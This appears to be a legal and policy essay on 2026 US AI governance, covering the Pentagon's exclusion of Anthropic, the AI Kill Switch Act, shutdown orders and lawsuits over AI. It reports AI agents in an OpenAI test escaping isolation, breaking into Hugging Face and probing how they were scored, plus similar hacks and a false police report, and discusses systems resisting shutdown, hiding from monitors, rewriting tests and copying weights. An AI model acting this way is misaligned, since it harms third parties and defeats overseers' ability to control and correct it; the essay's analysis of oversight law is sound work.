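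This argument does not depend on Michael's main claim, that Anthropic could manipulate Claude after installation. The government had dropped that claim by the time of the ruling, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). The majority found it enough that Anthropic trains the model and can supply updates. Thayer, who filed a brief supporting the Pentagon, defends the government on similar grounds in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026), writing that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty created when an essential supplier reserves control over lawful military uses.

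The two incidents are weaker evidence than they first appear. The CDC was using the commercial version of Claude rather than the government version, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. An Anthropic executive had asked a contractor about the overseas operation, but Amodei told the Pentagon before the designation that the company had no objection. The government also conceded in California that Claude is no riskier than any other "black box" model. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that Rao called Claude "a fundamental black box" at the hearing in Washington, but that is equally true of the models the Pentagon would use instead.

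The Pentagon could clearly have stopped buying Claude. It said it went further because Claude might still reach it inside other contractors' products. Katsas accepted the Pentagon's preference for a "clean break" over checking every system. Lin pointed out that Michael's assessment never mentions this problem, and that ordinary debarment also keeps a company out of most larger subcontracts. Debarment normally comes with advance notice and a chance to respond, so the Pentagon could have dealt with subcontractors and still heard from Anthropic first.

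### Judge Henderson's dissent

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson would have ruled for Anthropic on the meaning of FASCSA. She argued that "otherwise manipulate" ends a list that includes sabotage and malicious functions, so it should cover only similarly hostile or deceptive manipulation. Anthropic had stated its restrictions openly.

The majority replied that "manipulate" appears twice in the definition and does not always imply bad intent. It could also point to Congress's choice of "any person" in 2018, eight years after writing "adversary" into section 3252. That choice shows that the supplier need not be an enemy, but it is weaker evidence of what the supplier must do. Henderson's reading also gives the word "maliciously" a purpose, since Congress would have had little reason to mention malicious functions if any deliberate limit on a product counted as manipulation.

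The broad reading also covers nearly every supplier. The National Law Review gives the example of an online software company that can cut off customers who do not pay, and so could "deny" the government access. A developer that sends out updates could also be a risk. Presumably no secretary would exclude all these suppliers, but an official could use the power against almost any of them. MeriTalk quotes Henderson's description of the contractor's position: "Agree to the Secretary's demands or risk being designated a national security threat".

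### When a customer threatens exclusion

A customer who only threatens to buy elsewhere is bargaining, not coercing. Anthropic had accepted that the Pentagon might switch suppliers and had offered to help with the transition. A switch would have cost Anthropic at most its Pentagon business, and the 2025 agreement was worth at most $200 million over two years.

If "multiple billions" means at least $2 billion, the designation threatened a loss at least ten times the value of that agreement. The estimate is Anthropic's own and includes the effect of Hegseth's unlawful ban on all commercial dealings, so the FASCSA exclusion alone would cost less. Katsas was sceptical about the reputational harm and noted that Anthropic's valuation had reportedly risen above $900 billion. Lin gave little weight to the company's financial success after March, because by then her preliminary injunction was protecting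 it from most of the measures.

Hegseth's two threats also contradicted each other. Under the Defense Production Act he would have treated Anthropic as essential to national security, and under the procurement statutes as a danger to it. This suggests he chose them to pressure the company. Michael's email of 4 March suggests the same, since he was still trying to close a deal with a company he had described two days earlier as an unacceptable threat.

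Anthropic refused and sued despite the threat, but companies with less money or fewer other customers may be more likely to give in. Trade associations told Lin that their members feared similar treatment, and employees of AI companies warned that colleagues would speak less freely about risks. These are predictions from people with a stake in the case, and nobody has measured how many suppliers have changed their terms.

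The charge of coercion is therefore right about the designation, but not about the Pentagon's decision to stop buying Claude. The enforcement pyramid also relies on severe sanctions to make negotiation work, but those sanctions are for breaking the law, and Anthropic had broken neither a law nor its contract. The Pentagon used the sanction to get better terms, and it can now cite the D.C. Circuit's ruling when it makes the same threat to other suppliers.

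### The request for a rehearing

On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing in its petition that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026) and conflicts with the court's own decisions on due process. The government opposed the request on 18 November, saying that the case raises no legal question of broad significance (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026).

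The full court had not announced a decision by 20 November. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the court to take the case because it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. Three cases are a small sample, but the conflict with the Hesai decision gives the judges another reason to take the case.

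Lin's permanent injunction still blocks the section 3252 designation, but it does little to help Anthropic at the Pentagon because the FASCSA exclusion remains in force. The California win would have been enough if Hegseth had used only section 3252. A second article in the National Law Review advises contractors to keep treating the FASCSA exclusion as binding.

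## The AI Kill Switch Act and AI systems that act outside their developer's control

The Pentagon excluded Anthropic partly over fears about what Claude might do, whereas the AI Kill Switch Act followed an actual incident. In July 2026 OpenAI had to disclose that hundreds of AI agents (programs that use a model to carry out tasks on their own) running on its models had escaped from a test and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers store and share AI models. Two days later, two members of Congress introduced the bill, which would let the government order such systems shut down.

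### The break-in at Hugging Face

OpenAI was testing how well its models could carry out cyberattacks and had deliberately left some safeguards off. The agents in the test ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already publicly available, and on a more capable unreleased model. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026), drawing on investigations published in August, reports that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart found a way to communicate, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and reached the open internet. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Outside investigators concluded that the agents were mainly trying to find out how the test was scoring them.

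According to Virtualization & Cloud Review's *Just Before Hugging Face Breach, 'AI Kill Switch' Bill Was Introduced* (2026), the agents got into some of Hugging Face's internal datasets and obtained several service credentials, but the company found no sign that they had altered the models it hosts for the public. Hugging Face stopped the intrusion itself and announced it on 16 July without knowing whose agents they were. OpenAI took responsibility on 21 July. *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the agents had also compromised a client of Modal, another technology firm.

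In *OpenAI's rogue hacking incident sparks bipartisan bill*, Thubron reported that some sceptics blamed sloppy engineering and others suspected a publicity stunt. The engineering may well have been sloppy, but the incident is no less worrying, because the agents did something nobody had asked for and their developer took days to trace it.

Other companies then disclosed similar incidents, all involving cybersecurity tests. On 30 July Anthropic reported that its models had hacked three companies, after a misunderstanding with a testing partner left the test connected to the internet. Meta disclosed a case in August. In September The Indian Express reported that Google's Gemini had hacked three companies.

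### Which companies and incidents the bill covers

Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on 23 July. It would require large AI companies to keep the technical ability to stop their systems, and would let the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) order them to use it. DHS would act through its cybersecurity agency, CISA.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) covers a system if the computing power used to develop it would cost more than $100 million at US cloud prices. It covers a company that offers such a system to others online and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. Companies that offer a system only for personal, academic or non-commercial use are exempt. DHS would have to update these definitions within 90 days and then every year.

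The revenue test may not cover new models, because a model released in March earned nothing the year before. If the test applies to each model separately, a company's newest and probably most capable model is exempt until at least the following January. If it applies to all the company's large models together, OpenAI meets it based on last year's sales. The wording allows either reading, so DHS would need to specify in its rules which one applies.

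DHS could issue an emergency order only after determining that a "covered incident" had occurred. The bill lists four kinds:

- sabotage of, or interference with, a lawful instruction to shut the system down;
- unintended conduct by the system that causes at least 10 deaths or $100 million in economic damage;
- concealment by the system of a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism;
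- a "loss-of-control scenario", in which the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, for instance by changing its own safety restrictions or gaining unauthorised access to its own weights.

The loss-of-control category is very broad. If a programmer asks an AI agent to fix faulty software and the agent instead rewrites the test that would have revealed the fault, DHS could say the agent pursued an unintended goal, although few people would consider it an emergency. But the bill is also narrow, because it requires that an incident has already happened. Strong evidence that a model is about to cause a disaster would not be enough unless the model had already hidden something, resisted shutdown or pursued a goal of its own.

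The Hugging Face break-in might not have counted either. The bill excludes anything that happens during red-teaming (attacking a system to find its flaws) or "other structured testing". Anadolu Agency and Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) raise this problem. DHS could argue that the bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, which the agents had left. But the bill does not define "other structured testing", and one of the two models was not yet available to customers.

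The draft fits poorly partly because it is dated 13 July, before either company had disclosed anything. Lieu and Moran cannot have written it with this incident in mind. They could fix much of the problem by excluding only events that stay inside the test environment.

### What DHS could order

Lieu presents the bill as an improvement on the export-control order that took Anthropic's models offline in June. He calls that order a "blunt trade instrument" with no graduated options. The bill directs DHS to consider a range of responses when it writes the rules for companies. A company might have to be able to slow a system down, limit who can use it, disable one of its capabilities, suspend it, shut it down, or move the services that depend on it to a backup or an earlier version.

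This resembles an enforcement pyramid, except that DHS would not have to try milder measures first. An emergency order must be "proportionate to the nature and immediacy" of the incident, and DHS could order a shutdown at the outset if it judged the incident serious enough.

A company that receives an order must preserve the model's weights and operating records, notify users as far as practicable, and confirm that it has carried out the order. DHS must then verify compliance, for example by audit or on-site inspection, and report to Congress. Because the company keeps the weights, it can restart a model that DHS stopped by mistake, which it could not do after deleting a model under an FTC order.

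The ordinary reporting duty allows much more time. A company has 15 days after becoming aware of an incident to report it to DHS, so it could lawfully wait two weeks to disclose that a system had resisted being switched off, and DHS could not respond until it heard about the incident.

### If DHS shut down a hospital's model by mistake

Imagine that several hundred hospitals use one company's model to check prescriptions and to pick out urgent scans. Monitoring software reports that the model is hiding its actions, and DHS orders a shutdown. In fact the monitoring software is faulty and the model has done nothing wrong. Under the bill, events would run as follows:

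1. The order takes effect without any prior notice or hearing. The hospitals learn of it from the company, or when their software stops working.
2. The company has 48 hours to ask DHS to reconsider. The model stays off in the meantime.
3. DHS has five days to decide. If it does not answer, the request fails automatically.
4. The company can ask the D.C. Circuit to review the order, provided that it files within 60 days of the order.

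If the company and DHS each use all the time they have, the hospitals go without the model for a week, and the company may still get no explanation. The bill does not clearly require the company to go to DHS first, so the company might ask the court at once to suspend the order. In April the same court refused to suspend the Pentagon's exclusion of Anthropic.

It is defensible for DHS to act before holding a hearing when a dangerous system is running, but a prompt hearing should follow, and the bill provides none on the order itself. A company that receives a mistaken order can only petition DHS, which issued it, and DHS can reject the petition by not responding. Requiring DHS to give written reasons within two days would take little effort and might quickly expose a faulty monitor.

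Even so, the company would be better off than Anthropic was in June, because it would have a deadline for an answer and a clear right to go to court. Unlike the export-control law, the bill contains no exemption from the Administrative Procedure Act, so judges would presumably ask whether the evidence supported the order.

The hospitals would fare worse, because under the bill only the company can petition DHS or ask for review. The hospitals know best how the shutdown is affecting patients, but nobody has to hear them. The bill mentions the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure only as something for DHS to consider when it writes its rules. When DHS issues an order, it must match its response to the incident, but the bill does not require it to weigh the harm of stopping the system.

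Perez treats this problem as an old one, comparing an escalator's red button, which anyone can press, with a process plant, which must be shut down in sequence. An order could shut down a model in stages too, cutting off its most dangerous abilities first and giving hospitals time to move to an earlier version. Perez also recommends fallbacks that do not depend on AI. Hospitals need these anyway, because an ordinary outage would stop the same software.

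The bill doesn't specify when a company may switch its model back on. An order has no expiry date, and there is no list of conditions the company must meet before restarting. Perez surveyed 40 instruments on AI governance from the United States, Europe, China, Korea and Vietnam, and found that only seven contained binding requirements on stopping a system. None fully explained how to coordinate a stop, what to preserve or when operation could resume. The Kill Switch Act covers preservation reasonably well but omits resumption.

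### Would the fines deter OpenAI?

The bill allows fines of up to $2 million a day for violating its general rules and up to $20 million a day for violating its emergency provisions. Both require notice and an opportunity for a hearing. The Next Web reported in November that OpenAI took in $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, or about $109 million a day. The maximum emergency fine is about 18% of that daily amount, and the maximum general fine is less than 2%.

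If an order would stop more than 18% of OpenAI's sales, the company would take in more money by ignoring it than it would pay in fines. But stopping a model also saves the cost of running it. If that cost is half of what customers pay, the order would have to stop about 37% of sales before ignoring it was more profitable than complying. Many customers would also switch to one of OpenAI's other models, which might make the loss from a shutdown much smaller.

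For the smallest company covered, with $500 million in annual revenue, the same $20 million fine would be nearly 15 times its daily revenue of about $1.4 million. A cap based on turnover, like the EU's, would treat large and small companies more evenly. But a daily fine keeps growing. At OpenAI's third-quarter revenue rate, the EU's 3% cap would be about $1.2 billion, and fines of $20 million a day would pass that after 60 days.

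OpenAI would be unlikely to defy an order openly. The bill lets the attorney general ask a federal court for "appropriate relief", which would probably include an injunction, and executives who disobey an injunction can go to jail for contempt. In June, Anthropic switched off its models within hours when the Commerce Department threatened prosecution. The fines matter more for less visible failures, such as a company never building a reliable way to shut its system down, but the maximum fine for those is only $2 million a day.

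### Copies that the developer cannot switch off

A shutdown order works only on machines that the company controls. If a copy of the weights is running on other machines, it will keep running after the company switches off its own servers. This could happen if the company published the weights, a thief took them or, most worryingly, the AI system copied itself. The incidents of summer 2026 were break-ins, and Perez does not describe any of the agents copying its own weights.

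Lieu accepts that the bill does not deal with published weights. He explains in *'AI Kill Switch' bill needs to be passed this year* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026) that people can download models with published weights and change them however they like, so the government can't work with the developer to fix them. The bill does cover a system that gains access to its own weights without permission, but only as grounds for an order to the company. DHS could use subpoenas to investigate where a copy had gone, but it could not order a cloud provider to turn the copy off unless that provider was itself a covered company.

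Perez notes that Congress has passed no law on stopping AI systems in operation. The June executive order directs the attorney general to prioritize prosecuting anyone who uses AI to break into or damage computers. That helps against a hacker who runs a stolen model, but if a copy runs without human direction, prosecutors may have nobody to charge.

The first difficulty would be finding the copy. The proposed Stop Rogue AI Act, which two House members announced on 9 September, would have the standards agency NIST develop ways to discover and control AI agents. According to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026), its guidelines would cover how organisations track agents, verify who built them and monitor what they do. The guidelines would help a bank notice a strange agent on its own network, but would do much less to find one on servers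 whose owner was not looking or did not want to cooperate.

Perez proposes emergency powers to order a stop at the "infrastructure layer", which would include the cloud companies that supply computing power. This is promising because a frontier model needs a lot of specialised hardware, and most of it has an identifiable owner. It would also work before anyone knew who had built the system. Between 16 and 21 July, DHS could not have addressed an order under the Kill Switch Act to OpenAI, because Hugging Face did not know that the agents were OpenAI's. A smaller model that runs on a few ordinary machines would be much harder to stop this way.

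### Whose rights a search would affect

An AI system has no property or privacy rights, but the computer it runs on always belongs to someone. The owner might be a criminal, a cloud company or a hospital that the system has broken into. Other customers may keep private files on the same machine. The system's weights may be the developer's trade secret even after someone has stolen them.

In the United States, the Fourth Amendment generally requires officials to get a warrant before they search someone's computer. Federal criminal procedure already lets a judge approve a remote search when someone has used technical means to hide the computer's location. In 2021 the FBI went further and got court approval to delete malicious code from hundreds of hacked American computers. Many of the victims learned of the operation only afterwards.

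That operation is probably the closest precedent for removing a runaway copy, but the hackers' code had no lawful use on those computers. Someone who downloads published weights under a licence has usually done nothing wrong by running them. Officials would need new legal authority to delete that person's copy, and the owner would have a strong claim to a hearing. A judge could first order the owner to disconnect the machine and keep the files.

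An American warrant does not give officials power over a computer in another country, so they would depend on the local authorities, much as European regulators depend on American courts to collect from Clearview. Nobody could be sure they had found every copy, which is also a problem with the FTC's deletion orders. A few writers conclude that governments should also be ready to bargain with such systems.

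### How injunctions fit AI agents

An injunction is a court order requiring someone to do something or to stop doing it. Judges enforce injunctions by punishing people who disobey them. An AI agent cannot be fined or jailed and has no legal personality, so the injunction has to name a person or company that can control the agent.

Choosing that person is often difficult. One company may train the model, another build an agent on it, a customer set the agent's task and a cloud provider run the computers. Perez argues that existing legal ways of stopping an activity are poorly suited to this arrangement because several parties share control, a stop at one point may leave the activity running elsewhere, and a capable system may work around the attempt to halt it. An injunction against one customer, for example, would not stop copies of the agent that other customers are running.

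Perez also separates four questions that the phrase "kill switch" conflates: what someone can technically interrupt, who has the authority to do it, what evidence justifies it, and whose knowledge counts. A judge asked to stop an agent would have to answer all four, probably within hours and while the developer holds most of the evidence. Perez therefore wants supervising authorities and independent evaluators to have an enforceable right to see the evidence.

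American courts have dealt with runaway software before. In 2011 the Justice Department sued 13 unidentified people behind Coreflood, a program that had infected a huge number of computers and stolen financial information. The court let the government take over the program's control system and send infected machines in the United States a command to stop running it. The order was useful even though no defendant had appeared, because it authorised officials to act themselves. However, Coreflood stopped running when it received the command, so the case doesn't show that a similar order would work against an AI system that had learned to ignore or evade such commands.

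Perez had two language models from different laboratories independently classify about 1,400 reported incidents to see how often anyone stops a harmful AI system. No one stopped the system in about 80% of the 1,213 incidents that remained in the analysis. Perez also examined what was missing when someone could have stopped the system but did not. It was mostly legal authority or institutions for economic and informational harms, and mostly the technical means for AI agents and physical harms.

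Those figures depend on the judgement of two language models, and on which incidents people report. A system that its operator quietly switches off in time may never appear in the data. Still, the result supports a part of the Kill Switch Act that has attracted less attention, the duty of companies to build and maintain working controls. For AI agents, that duty may matter more than the government's power to order companies to use the controls.

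### Other bills and where they stand

Congress has several other proposals for stopping AI models. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three most ambitious, each of which would create a regulator in the Commerce Department. Anthropic has also circulated a draft.

| Proposal | Who could stop a model, and when | Who tests models | Status in early December 2026 |
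|---|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act | DHS, after a covered incident | Nobody before release | In the House Homeland Security Committee |
| FRONTIER Act, July version | Commerce Secretary, if a company's actions pose an "imminent catastrophic risk" | Licensed independent organisations | In the House Energy and Commerce Committee; its co-author is revising it |
| MONITOR Act | The new regulator, by refusing approval before release | Independent organisations | Introduced in the Senate |
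| SAFE AI Act | Commerce Secretary, by blocking release or issuing an emergency order | Government staff inside the companies | Discussion draft |
| Anthropic's draft | A federal judge, at the Commerce Department's request | Registered independent evaluators | Shared privately with members of Congress |

Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would create a licensing system. Hashim and colleagues think it would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does. That could help a developer in the position OpenAI was in with GPT-5.6, when it had no published rules to rely on. Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive of the three bills and sets no binding federal safety standards. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that it would add disclosure and audit duties for AI systems that help to build new models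 with little human involvement.

The SAFE AI Act would deal best with an incident like July's. Evaluators would test models before a company used them internally, so the tests would cover unreleased models. The bill would also make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties, so a company in Hugging Face's position would have a claim for damages. Its main weakness is delay. The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately, but most of the other measures would not start for 18 months.

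Hashim and colleagues compare powers and timing but not routes of appeal, which could matter just as much to a developer. Those routes would depend largely on whether Congress copied the exemption from court review it gave export controls.

According to Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI*, which relays a Politico report, Anthropic's draft bill would let only the Commerce Department suspend a model. The department would first have to persuade a federal judge in Washington that the model posed a foreseeable and imminent danger of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or severely injuring more than 50 people. The danger would also have to come from a cyberattack, a biological weapon or a model evading its developer's control.

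Anthropic has an interest in this rule after what happened to it in June. But the rule has merit, because judges can issue temporary orders within hours, and a judge could hear about the hospitals before the model was shut off. The thresholds are harder to defend. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) notes that no disclosed incident has caused damage on that scale. If a model had broken into several companies but officials could not yet show that a billion-dollar disaster was imminent, they would have to leave it running. A lower threshold for a short pause and a higher one for a long suspension would make more sense.

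Other legislators want stricter rules or earlier intervention. Henrys's *White House monitors OpenAI's 'rogue' AI incident as lawmakers propose 'kill switch'* reports that Senator Mark Warner proposed in July that the most powerful models go to the National Security Agency for testing before release. Senator Bernie Sanders wants to ban superintelligence permanently, break up companies that violate the ban and imprison their executives. TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'* reports that Sanders plans to revive the proposal in January.

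None of these proposals is law. Bills that Congress does not pass by 3 January 2027 will lapse, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. Lieu wants a vote on the Kill Switch Act before then. If it fails, he will be in a stronger position in January, when he joins the House Democratic leadership and Democrats take control of both chambers.

Democrats will still need Republican votes. They will have 56 seats in the Senate, four short of the 60 needed to overcome a filibuster. In September, President Trump called the idea that AI will take over and destroy the world a "hoax", and he might veto a strong bill. To override a veto in a full Congress, Democrats would need 11 more senators and about 31 more House members.

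## Customers and advocacy groups in court: who has standing to sue

Under the AI Kill Switch Act, only the company that received a shutdown order could ask for a review. Anyone else who objects to what officials or developers do with AI has to bring their own claim, and in the United States must prove standing to do so. Two lawsuits from 2026 raised this problem. In June, the start-up Legion LegalTech sued the US government for cutting off its access to an AI model. In November, Public Citizen and three other nonprofits sued five AI developers to stop them from building more powerful models.

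### Legion and the loss of Fable 5

Legion, based in San Jose, sells software that helps lawyers draft documents and manage cases, and it relies on Anthropic's models. It lost access to Fable 5 on 12 June, when Anthropic switched the model off to comply with the Commerce Department's export-control letter. On 23 June, Legion asked a federal court in Washington to cancel the order, according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026). Anthropic, which was still negotiating with officials, did not join the suit.

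Legion LegalTech's complaint called the harm "immediate, irreparable, and existential". It also claimed a "contractual right and license" to use Fable 5, a phrase quoted in MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5* (2026). "Existential" is hard to credit because the model had been available for little more than three days, as Gizmodo's *Someone Is Suing the U.S. For Making Them Go Without Anthropic’s Fable* points out. To have standing, though, a claimant needs only a real loss, even a small one. The size of the loss matters more for a preliminary injunction, which requires harm that a later victory could not repair.

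The government had sent its order to Anthropic, so Legion also had to connect the order to its own loss:

1. The Commerce Department required a licence before any foreign national could use the model.
2. Anthropic could not reliably check nationality, so it switched the model off for everyone.
3. Legion's software and its developers lost the model.
4. If a judge cancelled the order, Anthropic would switch the model back on.

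The second step would probably have survived an objection from the government that the letter did not forbid Americans to use Fable 5. In the fuel producers' case, the Supreme Court let judges draw commonsense inferences about how a regulated company will react, and Anthropic's reaction was easy to predict. The order would also have shut out some of Legion's developers, who were Canadians working in Canada, even if Anthropic could have checked every user. Anthropic began restoring the model the day after the department lifted the controls, which supports the last step.

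Legion would have found it harder to win the case than to get into court, because Congress exempted export controls from the usual judicial review. One argument might have survived that exemption. According to the Harvard Law Review essay, Legion contended that the model and its answers were "informational materials", which the export-control act partly protects.

### An order that ended before a judge could rule

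Federal courts decide only live disputes. The Commerce Department withdrew the controls on 30 June, a week after Legion sued, and Legion then dropped the case. The government normally has 60 days to answer a complaint, so its answer would have been due in late August. Judges can hear a request for a preliminary injunction sooner, but the Washington court's rules usually allow 21 days for a hearing, and the order lasted only 18 days.

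Legion might have been able to keep the case alive even though the order no longer affected it. Courts make an exception when the government could repeat a short-lived action against the same party, and another when a defendant stops voluntarily but could easily start again. The head of the export-control bureau strengthened that argument in July, when he told Congress that the bureau still had tools to limit the distribution of models. But Legion would have had to keep paying lawyers, and a win would have brought no damages, because in this kind of case a judge can cancel an order but cannot make the government pay for lost business.

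One of Legion's lawyers, Diana Shutzer, said the case was about whether an agency can shut off commercial AI "without warning, without evidence, and without process" (Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*). No court has decided that question. If officials can get what they want from a developer within a few weeks and then lift the order, customers may never get a ruling on whether it was legal.

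### Why a feared catastrophe is hard to plead

Legion had already lost something when it sued. People who fear what AI will do in future usually have not, and federal courts have turned them away. In 2025 Tamlyn Hunt, a lawyer and AI safety advocate in Hawaii, asked a federal judge to keep OpenAI's products out of the state until the company had adopted comprehensive safety measures. The U.S. District Court for the District of Hawaii's *Hunt v. OpenAI, Inc* (2025) dismissed the complaint, with permission to amend most of it, because Hunt had shown neither a sufficient injury nor that the ban would remedy it:

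- **Injury:** A threatened injury must be "certainly impending", and Hunt described what AI "could" or "may" do to jobs, tourism and Hawaiian culture. Hunt's expertise did not amount to a personal stake either.
- **Remedy:** Hunt had not explained how banning OpenAI from Hawaii would solve these problems when other companies could go on offering similar systems there.

The judge also objected that Hunt faced only risks that other residents shared. That objection is fair for a complaint about tourism, but it would not fit well if the claimant feared a catastrophe that killed everyone in Hawaii, since being killed is a personal injury however many others die. Timing is a bigger obstacle, because nobody can say which model would cause such a catastrophe or when, and by the time a claimant could, an injunction might be useless.

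A company that has already suffered a smaller incident has a stronger case for standing. Hugging Face, for example, could cite the July break-in by OpenAI's agents. But that injury would support a claim against OpenAI over the break-in much more easily than it would support an order to stop the whole industry.

### The nonprofits' suit in San Francisco

Public Citizen, Heat Initiative, the Alliance for Secure AI and Irreplaceable Education Fund sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division in a California state court on 12 November. The nonprofits want an immediate injunction barring each company from developing or deploying any system more capable than its best current model, according to Athrappully (2026), in *AI Labs Say Their Tech Could Kill Everyone*.

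Their claim rests on California's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful and unfair business practices. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) lists the five practices that the complaint calls unlawful:

- letting AI systems improve themselves recursively;
- trying to build AI that matches or surpasses human intelligence;
- releasing advanced models that could cause a catastrophe;
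- releasing models that break into other people's computers;
- releasing models that their developers may be unable to contain.

Much of the evidence comes from the companies themselves. The complaint quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who put the chance that AI's future goes "really, really badly" at about 25%. It also cites a securities filing in which Anthropic warned that the entire insurance industry might not be able to cover a catastrophe. The filing helps the nonprofits explain why they want an injunction now, since damages would be worth little if nobody could pay them.

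Before 2004, almost anyone could sue on the public's behalf under the Unfair Competition Law. Voters then restricted private claims to people who have "lost money or property" because of the practice they challenge. The four groups base their claims on money they have already spent rather than on harm they fear in the future. They say they had to divert resources from other planned work to deal with the threats from each company's models, according to Boston 25 News' *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*.

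In *California Medical Association v. Aetna Health of California Inc*, Evans (2023), writing for a unanimous California Supreme Court, held that staff time an organisation spends responding to a business practice can count as lost money. The organisation must have had a genuine mission before the dispute, the practice must threaten that mission, and the spending must be separate from the cost of suing. The doctors' association had spent more than 200 hours of staff time responding to a policy of the health insurer Aetna, including writing to regulators and advising its members, according to Gibson Dunn's *California Supreme Court Holds Organizational Plaintiffs Have Standing to Sue Under UCL* (2023). The association had shown only enough to go to trial, according to the passage quoted by the law firm GMSR.

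A year later, the US Supreme Court took a stricter view in the mifepristone case, holding that an organisation cannot create standing by spending money to oppose a policy. The nonprofits therefore have good reason to be in state court. Moving the case to federal court might not help the companies much, because a federal judge who found no standing would normally have to send it back to state court rather than dismiss it.

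The nonprofits still have to prove that they diverted resources from other work. Public Citizen campaigns on many issues, including drug prices and trade, so it may be able to name projects that lost staff to its AI work. The Alliance for Secure AI will find this harder if it already planned to warn about AI. Heat Initiative can point to time it spent addressing chatbots that harm children, but the injunction it wants would leave today's chatbots on sale.

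No defendant had filed a response by 13 November, according to Bot Mutiny. Companies normally have 30 days after receiving the papers, so responses may not be due until mid-December. They may resemble OpenAI's reply to Hunt, in which the company argued that nuisance law does not cover "potential and abstract harm" from a lawful product, and that a court could not weigh such broad social interests without making policy (MLex's *OpenAI seeks to dismiss Hawaii lawsuit over safety commitments* (2025)).

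The nonprofits answer that they should not have to wait for mass casualties, and that existing systems have already hacked companies, got into government databases and filed a false police report, according to the press release in Orlando Advocate's *Coalition of Nonprofits Files Landmark Lawsuit to Stop Development of Advanced AI*. This is a good answer to the charge that the harm is abstract, but it does less to justify the injunction. A judge would have to decide whether a new model is "more capable" if it is better at programming but worse at biology, and then supervise research at five companies for years.

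### Laws that only the attorney general can enforce

California and New York have both passed laws specifically about frontier models, but neither gives advocacy groups a right to sue.

| Law | Main duties | Who can sue | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Publish a safety framework, follow it and report serious incidents | The state attorney general; employees only over retaliation for reporting dangers | $1 million per violation |
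| New York's RAISE Act, in force from January 2027 | Similar duties | The state attorney general | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |

If a researcher discovers that a developer skipped a test required by its own safety framework, the researcher can publish the finding and write to the attorney general, but cannot make anyone act on it. Campaigners can similarly write to the European Commission.

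When only one official can enforce a law, that official can suspend it without a vote in the legislature by choosing not to enforce it. Colorado's law on AI in important decisions, such as hiring, carried this risk because it gave the attorney general exclusive power to enforce it. The attorney general, Phil Weiser, had called the law "really problematic", according to JURIST's *Colorado sued by xAI over supposed constitutional violations in new AI bill* (2026). After the US Justice Department joined xAI's lawsuit against the law, Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act* suggested that Weiser might choose not to enforce it.

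Attorneys general can also be more aggressive than private groups, and they can sue without having lost money. Florida's attorney general sued OpenAI in June 2026 and in September asked the judge to bar the company from developing new models without outside oversight, according to Hindustan Times' *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division*. Eight more states sued OpenAI in October. After Florida's request, OpenAI said it had paused training its most capable models until they had more safeguards, though it is not clear whether the lawsuit was the reason.

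The San Francisco case may show whether private groups can sue despite the limits in SB 53. California courts often let claimants use the Unfair Competition Law to challenge conduct that another statute prohibits, even if that statute gives them no right to sue, but not when the legislature has clearly ruled out private claims. Only the attorney general can seek penalties under SB 53, but the statute does not mention injunctions under other laws, so each side has an argument. The nonprofits rely on the state's general policy of promoting safe frontier AI. A claim that a developer had broken a specific promise in its framework would be easier for a judge to accept.

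### Challenging an agreement from outside

Outsiders have even weaker grounds to sue when a company agrees to an official request. For example, a security firm might have wanted GPT-5.6 during the 13 days when OpenAI offered it only to government-approved partners. If a competitor was on the list, the firm could cite lost business. But officials would reply that OpenAI had chosen its own customers, and the firm would have to name a law that the officials broke by making the request. The restriction would probably have ended before a hearing.

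A stronger challenge would need losses that result from the policy and a clear legal prohibition, as a deal over computer chips shows. In August 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell certain AI chips to China if it paid the government 15% of the revenue. Dong (2026) argues in *Trump's Illegal AI Chip Export Controls, and Who Can Challenge Them* that many outsiders could sue, including rival chipmakers, cloud companies that might lose Chinese customers, and American buyers facing longer waits. Their losses come from the export licences, and Trump's statements suggest that he would not have granted those without the payments. The export-control act also states that "no fee may be charged" for a licence application, a clear prohibition of the kind that courts will enforce despite the exemption from ordinary review.

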